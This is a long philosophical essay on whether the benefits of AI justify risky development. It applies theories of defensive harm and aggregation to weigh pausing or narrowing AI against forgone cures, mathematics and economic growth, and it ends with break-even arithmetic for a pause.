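Oberman's main example appears in the University of Edinburgh's account of a talk he gave. Attacker is about to kill Victim, and you can save Victim only by killing Attacker. A snake has also bitten Hiker, who will die unless you drive her to hospital at once. You have time to save Victim or Hiker, but not both. On the usual view, killing Attacker is necessary because nothing else will save Victim. Oberman thinks your aim should be to save a life, and that killing Attacker is unnecessary because you could save a life by driving Hiker to hospital.

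He supports part of this with a case involving one victim. A stroke will paralyse the left side of her body unless you inject her with a drug immediately. An attacker arrives with another drug, which will paralyse her right side, and you can stop him only by killing him. If you do, you will be too late to treat the stroke. Either way, she will lose the use of half her body, and she does not care which half. Killing the attacker to save her right side rather than her left seems plainly wrong, even though nothing else would prevent his attack.

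One can accept this verdict without accepting Oberman's view of Victim and Hiker, because the woman with the stroke is no worse off if you spare her attacker, whereas Victim will die. The Stanford Encyclopedia has a closer case. Two trolleys are each about to kill five people, and a bystander has time to divert only one. Diverting the first would kill a workman, while diverting the second would kill nobody. Clearly she should divert the second, although the five people on the first track will then die.

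One objection to Oberman is that saving a person from murder is more important than saving someone from a snakebite. He replies that it could be somewhat more important without being important enough to justify killing. He also doubts that the type of threat matters much to a rescuer. If you could save 100 people from an arsonist's fire or 101 from a fire started by lightning, he thinks you should save the 101.

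The marginal comparison that Lazar and McMahan recommend gives the same verdict about Attacker once it includes rescues of other people. Killing Attacker and driving Hiker to hospital each save one life, but killing Attacker also does a harm of *d*, the discounted weight of an attacker's death. If Attacker were about to kill two people, killing him would save one more life than helping Hiker would, and that extra life would outweigh *d*. So Oberman's revision need not prevent a rescuer from saving the larger group.

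The revision is less convincing when you have time to save both people. Oberman thinks that killing Attacker is then necessary if you will also save Hiker, but unnecessary if you will not. Suppose you are willing to help Victim but refuse to help Hiker. On this view you are not permitted to kill Attacker, so if you keep refusing, Victim and Hiker will both die. Victim could fairly complain that she must die because you don't care about someone else.

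Oberman's reasoning here resembles his example of a person escaping from a burning building who could carry out either a baby or a caged parrot. Carrying anything is so dangerous that he may leave both behind. But if he accepts the danger, he must save the baby rather than the parrot. The comparison supports helping Hiker when you can save only one person. It doesn't show that Victim should lose her protection when you could easily save both, since Victim, unlike the parrot, matters as much as anyone.

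The revision would also apply to much more than snakebite cases. Oberman reports that the best charities can save a life for $3,000 to $4,000, so someone about to kill in defence of a stranger can often save another stranger by donating. He accepts that this makes defensive killing much harder to justify, but allows several exceptions. A rescuer may favour her own daughter, reject an alternative that is too costly, or carry out special duties, as police officers do. Killing may also be justified if it would deter other attackers.

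### Poverty relief as an alternative to risky AI

If Oberman is right, a government that wants risky AI to save lives must consider alternatives such as vaccines and clean water, as well as ordinary medical research. Suppose a faster AI programme would save 100,000 of its citizens but expose many others to danger. If spending the same money on poverty at home would also save 100,000 citizens, the danger is unnecessary.

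The alternative has to work on the same scale, and what charities now pay to save a life is a poor guide to the cost at that scale. According to figures Oberman cites, the United States spent $806 billion on the Iraq war between 2001 and 2009. At $4,000 a life, that money would have saved about 200 million people, more than three times the number who now die each year from all causes. The cheapest opportunities would run out long before the money did, and each further life would cost more to save.

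Poverty relief also could not match a cure for ageing. A child saved from malaria might live for another sixty years, while on Bostrom's assumptions each survivor of a successful launch would gain more than a thousand. If superintelligence would do what Bostrom expects, Oberman's revision is therefore a weak objection to taking large risks to build it, though it is a strong objection to taking such risks for a few new medicines.

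A government might also intend both to develop AI and to fund other health programmes. Just as killing Attacker can be necessary if you will save Hiker too, a government that was already paying for every effective health programme could say that only AI would save the remaining patients. If it neglected those programmes, it could not say this, and patients who need AI would have a weaker case because their government neglected the poor. This is the same odd result as before. A better rule would let the government count the lives that only AI could save, and we could still condemn it for neglecting the others.

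Private developers are in a different position, since their investors expect a return and would probably not have given the money to charity. Giving it to poverty relief would require a sacrifice that investing does not, so Oberman's exception for personal sacrifice could apply. But then private developers are not like the person who risks his life to carry out a parrot, because they have not yet accepted any sacrifice for other people's sake. A developer that defends its risks by pointing to its willingness to sacrifice profits for sick people would find it harder to explain why it ignores cheaper ways to save them.

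People could also slow AI down and spend more on health. If the spending saved as many people as the delay killed, the total number of deaths would not rise. Some cancer patients who might have lived would still die, and they could complain that saving children from malaria does nothing for them. Oberman thinks this complaint does not settle what a government should do, because the children would have an equally strong complaint if it chose AI instead.

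### Whether small gains add up

Even if some economic gains count, we must still ask whether a small gain to each of a billion people can outweigh the deaths of a few. The best-known case comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Equipment has fallen on a worker in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers cannot free him without stopping the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If they wait an hour for the match to end, his injury will not get worse, but he will remain in pain.

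Scanlon thinks a man suffering electric shocks must be freed at once, even if this interrupts a football broadcast for any number of viewers. If the viewers' disappointment added up, enough viewers would justify leaving him trapped. But no viewer can say that missing fifteen minutes of football is as bad for her as an hour of electric shocks is for him. Scanlon's broader theory asks whether any individual could reasonably reject the principle behind an action, so many people's weak objections do not combine into a strong one.

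Comparing people only one at a time gives the wrong answer in other cases. It would be wrong to save one person's life rather than prevent a million people from becoming paralysed, even though no single paralysis is as bad as a death. Many philosophers therefore accept limited aggregation, on which claims can be added together only if each is serious enough compared with the claim on the other side. Van Gils and Tomlin call this the "Relevance View".

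The view needs a test of which harms are serious enough to count. In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), Alex Voorhoeve suggests asking whether a person would be permitted to avoid the smaller harm herself rather than save a stranger from the larger one. Nobody has to lose both legs to save a stranger's life, so enough lost legs could outweigh a death, but no number of headaches could, because everyone must put up with a headache to save a life. The test uses the same limit on required sacrifice that Quong applies to defenders.

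Whether small benefits add up makes a very large difference for AI. If they do, and a life is worth $10 million, as Jones assumes for Americans, giving $1,000 each to 10,000 people is as good as saving one life, and giving it to a billion people is as good as saving 100,000. Under limited aggregation, even a billion comfortable people's claims to $1,000 have no weight against a death. Deaths from disease do add up, as do severe disabilities and extreme poverty. A developer could therefore appeal to the benefits for a million cancer patients, but not to slightly higher pay for a billion comfortable people.

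But some economic gains are large. Five dollars a day comes to $73,000 over forty years, and the Relevance View can add gains within a single life. A doubling of income for life would be much larger. Most people think nobody has to give up half her income for life to save one stranger, so by Voorhoeve's test an economic loss that large could count against a death. Missing a doubling of income is less bad than losing half of it, and only half as bad if extra consumption loses value at the faster of the rates economists commonly use. Even so, limited aggregation may count some gains that Hurka would exclude because of their type.

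Hurka himself adds up lesser claims in the case of an invader who intends only to replace a country's government. One person's political freedom is worth much less than a life, but Hurka argues that millions of people's freedom, taken together, could help to justify a defensive war that kills some civilians. Someone who accepts limited aggregation can agree if political freedom is important enough to each person. Most people would find it much harder to accept such a war if the invader planned only to raise everyone's taxes by 1 per cent.

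McMahan adds up lesser wrongs too, but for a different reason. He imagines a government that censors the press, rigs elections and bans strikes, among other abuses. No single abuse would make the officials liable to be killed, but together the abuses might, because the same officials are responsible for all of them. This reasoning would not help justify endangering bystanders, who are not responsible for any of the abuses.

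The main difficulty for limited aggregation is that a series of small steps can lead from a death to headaches. Enough lost legs could outweigh a death, enough lost fingers could outweigh the legs, and so on down to headaches. If each group of harms is worse than the one before, enough headaches should be worse than a death. People who accept the Relevance View have to deny that conclusion and give up transitivity, which is the problem Temkin raised for McMahan's way of comparing several defensive options. Someone who adds up every benefit avoids the problem, but has to leave Scanlon's worker in pain if enough people are watching the match.

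### When everyone shares the risk

Scanlon's worker is already hurt when the rescuers decide, whereas the danger from AI is usually a small probability spread over billions of people. Scanlon recognised that this difference matters. He thought that building new transmitters to give many people a better picture could be permissible with reasonable precautions, even though it would probably injure some workers as badly as the man in his example. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Quong similarly thinks the overall benefits of careful driving justify it despite the danger to pedestrians.

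One explanation is based on each person's prospects before the outcome is known. On Jones's figure, a one in a million chance of death is about as bad as losing $10. If a new technology exposes everyone to that chance and gives everyone $1,000, each person has reason to welcome it because their gain exceeds their risk. This explanation therefore doesn't require weighing many people's small gains against one person's large loss.

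Now suppose the technology is an AI system that controls traffic, and its failures will kill people separately and at random. About 8,000 of the eight billion people exposed will die. In hindsight, each of them will have died so that other people could have $1,000, which seems like leaving the worker in the transmitter room. Philosophers disagree about whether to assess people's claims by their prospects before the decision or by what finally happens to them.

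Extinction would be different because either everyone would die or nobody would, so no survivors would enjoy money for which others had died. That removes one objection, but the deaths would be just as bad, and people who stood to gain little could still object to the risk. The argument from everyone's prospects also fails for larger risks, since $1,000 would not come close to making up for a 1 per cent chance of death.

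McMahan accepts a "compensated harm" justification, on which it can be permissible to harm someone if the same act prevents a greater harm to her. In a case he takes from Frances Kamm, bombing a munitions store reduces some civilians' food supply but frightens away criminals who would have killed them. He thinks that purely positive benefits, such as extra income, can also compensate the person who receives them, though other philosophers doubt it. The civilians in Kamm's case actually end up better off, whereas someone killed by an AI system only had good prospects beforehand.

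Looking at prospects also changes how cures compare with income. Suppose that one healthy person in 10,000 will die of a certain disease, and that AI would cure it. Before anyone knows who will fall ill, the cure reduces each person's risk of death by one in 10,000. On Jones's figure, that reduction is worth as much to each person as a $1,000 payment. Someone who treats the danger from AI as a tiny risk to everyone, but the disease as certain death for particular patients, is applying different standards to the two.

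This does not weaken the claim of a patient who is already dying, because her prospects are terrible without a cure. But many people who would die during a long delay are healthy today, and for now a faster cure offers each of them only a small reduction in risk.

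## What a slower or narrower path would really forgo

A slower or narrower path would only delay some of AI's benefits, such as the proof of a theorem, but a delayed cure would come too late for patients who die in the meantime. How much such a path would forgo therefore depends on which benefits would merely arrive later, how quickly riskier AI would deliver them, and how much of the same good people could get by safer means.

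### Gains that come late and gains that never come

Suppose a government delays a new AI system by one year, and everything the system would have done happens one year later. If it would have cured a woman's deafness, she spends one more year deaf and then gets the same cure. If it would have raised her pay, she goes a year without the raise. But someone who dies that year of a disease the system would have cured loses the benefit permanently. A later cure may also fail to repair damage that builds up during the delay. Bostrom imagines superintelligence regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys, but new neurons would not necessarily bring back a patient's memories.

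If the slower path delayed the cure by a year, the permanent loss would fall on people who needed it during that year. Later generations would have the cure on either path.

How much people lose also depends on which AI they can keep using. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would leave existing models in use, so a hospital that already used AI to read scans could keep using it. The hospital would forgo only what newer and larger models would have added. Such a pause would therefore not take away the benefits of today's AI, though those benefits are some evidence of what the next models might offer.

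### How long a cure takes to reach patients

AI has so far sped up mainly the early stages of drug development. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used it to design rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which progressively scars the lungs. According to MedPath's *AI Discovered Drug Rentosertib Shows Promising Phase IIa Results*, the company took 18 months to go from identifying a biological target to choosing a compound for preclinical testing. Its 22 candidate drugs from 2021 to 2024 took 12 to 18 months on average, compared with 2.5 to 4 years in traditional drug discovery. That would save one to three years per drug. The figures come from the company, which may have chosen easier targets than its competitors did.

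Testing the drug on patients takes much longer. Respiratory Therapy reports that an early trial had 71 patients. After 12 weeks, those taking 60 mg once a day could forcibly exhale an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could exhale 20.3 millilitres less. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had dosed the first patient in what it calls the world's first Phase III trial of a drug from generative AI. Phase III is usually the last stage of testing before approval. The trial will give 320 patients either rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. Its leader expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

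Half of patients with this disease die within two to four years of diagnosis. So even if the drug works and the trial goes smoothly, roughly half of the people diagnosed when the trial began will die before their doctors can prescribe it. Some patients die because drug regulators delay medicines to find out whether they are safe and effective. This policy is a precedent for accepting such losses, though a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, whereas a dangerous AI system could harm everyone.

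Long trials limit how much AI can achieve by speeding up discovery. Suppose that discovery takes three and a quarter years, the middle of the traditional range, and that trials and approval take another eight. Cutting discovery to fifteen months, the middle of Insilico's range, would shorten the whole process by 18 per cent. Even instant discovery would shorten it by only 29 per cent.

Some people expect AI to do much better than that. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei predicted that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He argued that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, and that regulators move much faster when a treatment has a large effect. Statistics partly support his argument, because the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect size, so a drug that works twice as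 well needs about a quarter as many patients. But those patients still have to take the drug long enough to reveal delayed side effects.

A real cure for ageing might be one of the quickest treatments to test. About 5 per cent of eighty-year-olds in rich countries die each year. If a treatment gave them the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties, a year-long trial with a thousand treated and a thousand untreated eighty-year-olds would record about 50 deaths in the untreated group and one in the treated group. The difference would be obvious, and many people would want the treatment at once, even without knowing its effects after thirty years. A drug that slowed ageing slightly would need a far longer trial.

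Slow trials do not by themselves reduce the harm of delaying AI. If a cure requires a new AI system and then eight years of testing, delaying the system by a year delays the cure by a year, just as it would if testing took a week. The delay does less harm when people have another way to find the cure. If chemists with existing tools could find the same drug in three and a quarter years, and the new system could find it in one and a quarter, even a ten-year pause would delay the drug by only two years, because the chemists could start work immediately. Delay also does less harm if promising drugs are already waiting for trials, since more candidates would not help anyone sooner.

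### Specialised and general models

Developers could also take a narrower path by building specialised biology models instead of more capable general ones. The protein-design results OpenAI published in November 2026 help show what this would forgo, because the work involved both kinds of model. Many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, so a model that can design small proteins to do this could help find drugs.

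In the main experiment, the general model GPT-6.2 proposed shapes for proteins meant to attach to one of five human targets. As Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, a specialised model called SolubleMPNN then chose their amino-acid sequences, and two others, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, selected the most promising candidates. A partner company made and tested 322 of them. Thirty-five attached to their targets, a success rate of 10.9 per cent. Every target had at least one success, but 18 of the 35 were for one target, and another target had only one.

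The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compared this with the 19 per cent that researchers reported when they introduced RFdiffusion, a specialised model for designing protein shapes. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate studies, but it gives no sign that the general model made success more likely.

General models did better at some other tasks. On one standard test of predicting how small molecules fit into proteins, GPT-6.2 scored 93 per cent and a specialised system scored 50 per cent. But OpenAI's best internal model did badly at predicting a protein's complete shape from its amino-acid sequence. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, it averaged 0.38 and ESMFold2 averaged 0.93. OpenAI noted that the models might have memorised some of the public structures in its tests, which would inflate their scores.

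A narrower path could forgo more as general models improve. In a computer test of designing proteins around a required feature, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, but OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements in 43.7 per cent of its designs, against RFdiffusion's 27.8 per cent. Success on a computer does not guarantee success in a laboratory. When OpenAI described GPT-4b micro, a specialised protein model, in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, it wrote that computer tests of such models are often of limited value because better scores may not make them more useful in practice.

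On this evidence, a laboratory that used only specialised protein models in late 2026 would have lost little in designing proteins that attach to a target, but more in predicting how drugs fit. It would also have lost some convenience, since researchers can tell a general model in plain language where a protein should attach and how many coils it should have. None of this work is close to producing a medicine, and Faisal points out that OpenAI published no data on how strongly the proteins attach or whether they are toxic.

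A treaty that limited the size of AI training runs could hold back specialised models too. OpenAI found that its biology model, GPT-4b micro, improved predictably as model size and data increased. The limit of 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues propose would eventually stop such gains unless regulators exempted models that can only do biology.

The narrower path would forgo the most if curing ageing requires something that specialised tools cannot do. Designing a protein to attach to a target is useful only to someone who knows which target matters. Bostrom expects superintelligence to guide all of medical science, which would include choosing the targets, planning the experiments and working out why treatments fail. No existing specialised model does all of that. Human scientists with better tools might cure ageing more slowly, but nobody knows how many more years they would need,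 and what patients would lose depends largely on that delay.

### What general systems have added to mathematics

General systems have already added a great deal to mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents added less than the 88 hours suggest.

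Other results are harder to credit to one human idea. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, roughly eleven for each one it solved or advanced, mostly with a single prompt each. In December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that a formal version of the proof passed computer proof checkers.

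General models produced the arguments, while specialised tools checked the proofs, so a narrower path would have forgone more in mathematics than in protein design. Mathematicians can also use a result almost at once, because a computer can often check a proof soon after a model writes it and there is no equivalent of a Phase III trial.

Most of what mathematics would lose from a delay is recoverable. If a one-year delay kept Claude from settling the invariant subspace problem in December 2027, mathematicians would still have the same answer a year later. Some of them would die without learning it, which is sad but very different from dying because a cure came late. The loss would be more serious if the theorem would have led to a medical advance or safer software. Otherwise, the delay postpones knowledge that is valuable for its own sake, and avoiding that can do little to justify endangering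 people.

### Income and the pace of institutions

Economists' estimates of how much AI will add to growth vary widely. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Daron Acemoglu estimated that it would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. He multiplied the share of economic activity that AI would affect in that time, 4.6 per cent, by an average cost saving of 14.4 per cent, which he took from experiments with early chatbots. AI agents in 2026 can do far more, so the share and the saving are probably both too low.

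At the other extreme, Growiec and Prettner argue that growth could rise towards 20 to 30 per cent a year once AI can do every economically valuable task. At present, machines and workers mostly complement each other. A firm that buys a second computer for every employee does not double its output, because its employees can still do only so much. If machines could do all the work, the firm could expand by adding machines alone, and the whole economy could grow about as fast as its stock of computing power, which has historically grown by 20 to 30 per cent a year.

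Growiec and Prettner's argument is theoretical, not a forecast based on what AI has done so far. They assume that investment will overcome shortages of energy and other inputs, and they note that new general-purpose technologies can leave productivity flat or reduce it while firms reorganise. Their argument also requires AI to do every essential task. If AI made nine-tenths of the work in a process instant and left the remaining tenth unchanged, output would rise tenfold, then stop rising until people sped up the last tenth.

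Software already shows how such bottlenecks can work. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. The gap between coding and releases is what one would expect if writing code were a little over a third of the work behind a release and the rest took as long as before. In that case, even instant coding would raise releases by only about 56 per cent. Programmers may also have used AI to write code that mattered less.

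Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a similar argument about society in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This fits the contrast between mathematics, where a computer can confirm a result, and business, where people have to decide what is worth making.

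If they are right, a short pause might forgo less benefit than the progress in AI capabilities suggests. If hospitals and firms need ten years to reorganise around the AI they already have, they would lose little from a one-year pause in new models, because they would still be learning to use the old ones. But if they will reorganise only when a much better model gives them a reason to, the pause would delay the whole process by a year. The software figures do not show which case is closer to the truth.

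### A year's delay counted in lives

Delaying a new AI system lets people die whom it would have saved, but the delay can make up for those deaths by lowering the risk that AI kills everyone. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year. If the system would prevent a share *f* of those deaths, a one-year delay means that 0.75*f* per cent of humanity die who would otherwise have lived. Lowering the risk of AI killing everyone by one percentage point saves, on average, 1 per cent of humanity. If every present life counts equally, the delay therefore breaks even when it lowers that risk by 0.75*f* percentage points.

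If the system would prevent half of all deaths, the break-even reduction is about 0.38 percentage points. If a death the system causes counts five times as much as one it would have prevented (a *k* of 5), the break-even reduction falls to 0.075 points.

| Share of a year's deaths that AI would prevent | Break-even reduction in risk, all deaths counted equally | Break-even reduction, caused deaths counted five times |
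|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0075 points | 0.0015 points |
| 10% | 0.075 points | 0.015 points |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.075 points |
| 100% | 0.75 points | 0.15 points |

The right value of *f* is the share of deaths the system would eventually prevent, even if it would start slowly. Suppose it would prevent 10 per cent of deaths in its first year, 30 per cent in its second and 50 per cent in every year after that. A one-year delay would lower the share of deaths prevented by 10 percentage points in the first year, 20 in the second and 20 in the third, after which the two paths would be level. These shortfalls add up to 50 per cent of one year's deaths. Slow trials would spread this loss over more years but wouldn't reduce it.

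A single drug would justify only a tiny risk. Respiratory Therapy estimates that about 5 million people have idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. If their median survival is three years and their chance of dying is the same every year, about one in five, or a million people, die each year. A drug that prevented a tenth of those deaths would save 100,000 lives a year. Delaying it for a year would be worthwhile if the delay lowered the risk of everyone dying by 0.0012 percentage points, or about one in 80,000. Only AI that helped against most major causes of death could save enough lives to offset a risk reduction of several tenths of a percentage point.

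The sum counts every life equally, regardless of how long it would last. Most people who die in a given year are old. If ordinary cures would add ten years to each life they save, while a catastrophe would take forty years from the average person, the break-even for *f* = 0.5 falls from 0.38 to about 0.09 points. If AI would cure ageing, counting lives equally is roughly right, because someone who dies waiting and someone killed by a failed launch both lose a chance of the same long life. Bostrom makes a similar comparison in his waiting condition, but assumes a much higher death rate.

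The sum also leaves out future generations, which would make delay more attractive if counted, and the pain and disability of people who survive the year, which would make it less so. It leaves out catastrophes that would kill many people but not everyone, and it treats the arrival of AI as one event. Bostrom acknowledges that superintelligence might instead emerge through a series of small advances, in which case delaying one advance would affect only that advance's share of the benefits and the risk.

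### A year's delay counted in income

Suppose AI would raise growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, as Jones assumes, and a pause delays this by a year. During that year, consumption grows by a factor of *e*^0.02 instead of *e*^0.10. Afterwards it grows at the same rate on both paths, so for as long as the faster growth lasts, the delay leaves consumption at *e*^−0.08 times what it would have been, or about 8 per cent lower.

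With an 8 per cent gap in consumption, people on the delayed path reach any given level only about ten months later than they otherwise would. Whether the gap closes depends on why the fast growth ends. If it ends because the economy has reached some natural limit, the delayed path reaches the same limit ten months later and the gap closes. If it ends on a fixed date, for instance because of a war, the gap remains.

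The loss from a delay depends on the growth forecast. If annual growth would rise from 1.75 to 30 per cent, as in Growiec and Prettner's main case, a one-year delay would leave later consumption about 25 per cent lower. If AI would add only 0.66 per cent to productivity over a decade, as Acemoglu estimates, and we assume the gain is spread evenly, the same delay would leave productivity about 0.07 per cent lower.

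Jones's assumptions also let us compare this loss with a risk of death. On those assumptions, a year of life is now worth six times annual consumption to an average American with forty years to live. If her coefficient of risk aversion is 2 and nothing is discounted, delaying the rise to 10 per cent growth is about as bad for her as losing 78 per cent of one year's consumption at its present level. Forty years of life with fast growth are worth about 270 times her present annual consumption, so the delay breaks even for her if it lowers her risk of death by about 0.29 percentage points. For someone who consumes half as much, the break-even reduction is about 0.6 points.

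These figures rest on the assumptions that everyone's income grows at the same rate and that income can be traded against lives. If small gains to comfortable people cannot justify anyone's death, most of the American's loss no longer counts, but the losses of very poor people still do. The figures also leave out workers who would lose their jobs to AI and might welcome another year to prepare. On the other side, Bostrom cites a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which faster growth improves humanity's chance of long-run survival, even if it adds to the danger at first, because richer societies spend more on safety.

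### When a delay fails to reduce the risk

By this arithmetic, a delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk, and it might not. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a one-year delay lowers a 10 per cent risk by one percentage point, which would justify the delay even if AI could prevent every death. But the same research lowers a 1 per cent risk by only 0.1 points. With all deaths counted equally, the delay is then worthwhile only if AI would prevent less than about 13 per cent of deaths. If deaths we cause count five times as much as deaths we fail to prevent, that threshold rises to about 67 per cent.

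A country that pauses alone may not get a whole year. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before another country caught up. A six-month delay leads to half as many deaths as a one-year delay, so with *f* = 0.5 it breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.19 percentage points. If the Chinese company then launched an equally dangerous system, the pause would have led to those deaths without reducing the risk.

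A pause could also increase the risk, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead. Let *s* be the probability that a one-year pause works, *R* the percentage points by which it lowers the risk if it works, and *H* the percentage points by which it raises the risk if it fails. The pause breaks even when *sR* − (1 − *s*)*H* = 0.75*f*.

Suppose AI would prevent half of all deaths, and a pause has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by one point. If a failed pause would leave the risk unchanged, the average reduction is 0.6 points, above the 0.38 required. If a failed pause would raise the risk by one point, the average reduction is only 0.2 points, and the pause would lead to more deaths than it prevents. It would still be justified if deaths caused by AI counted five times as much as other deaths, since the required reduction would then be only 0.075 points.
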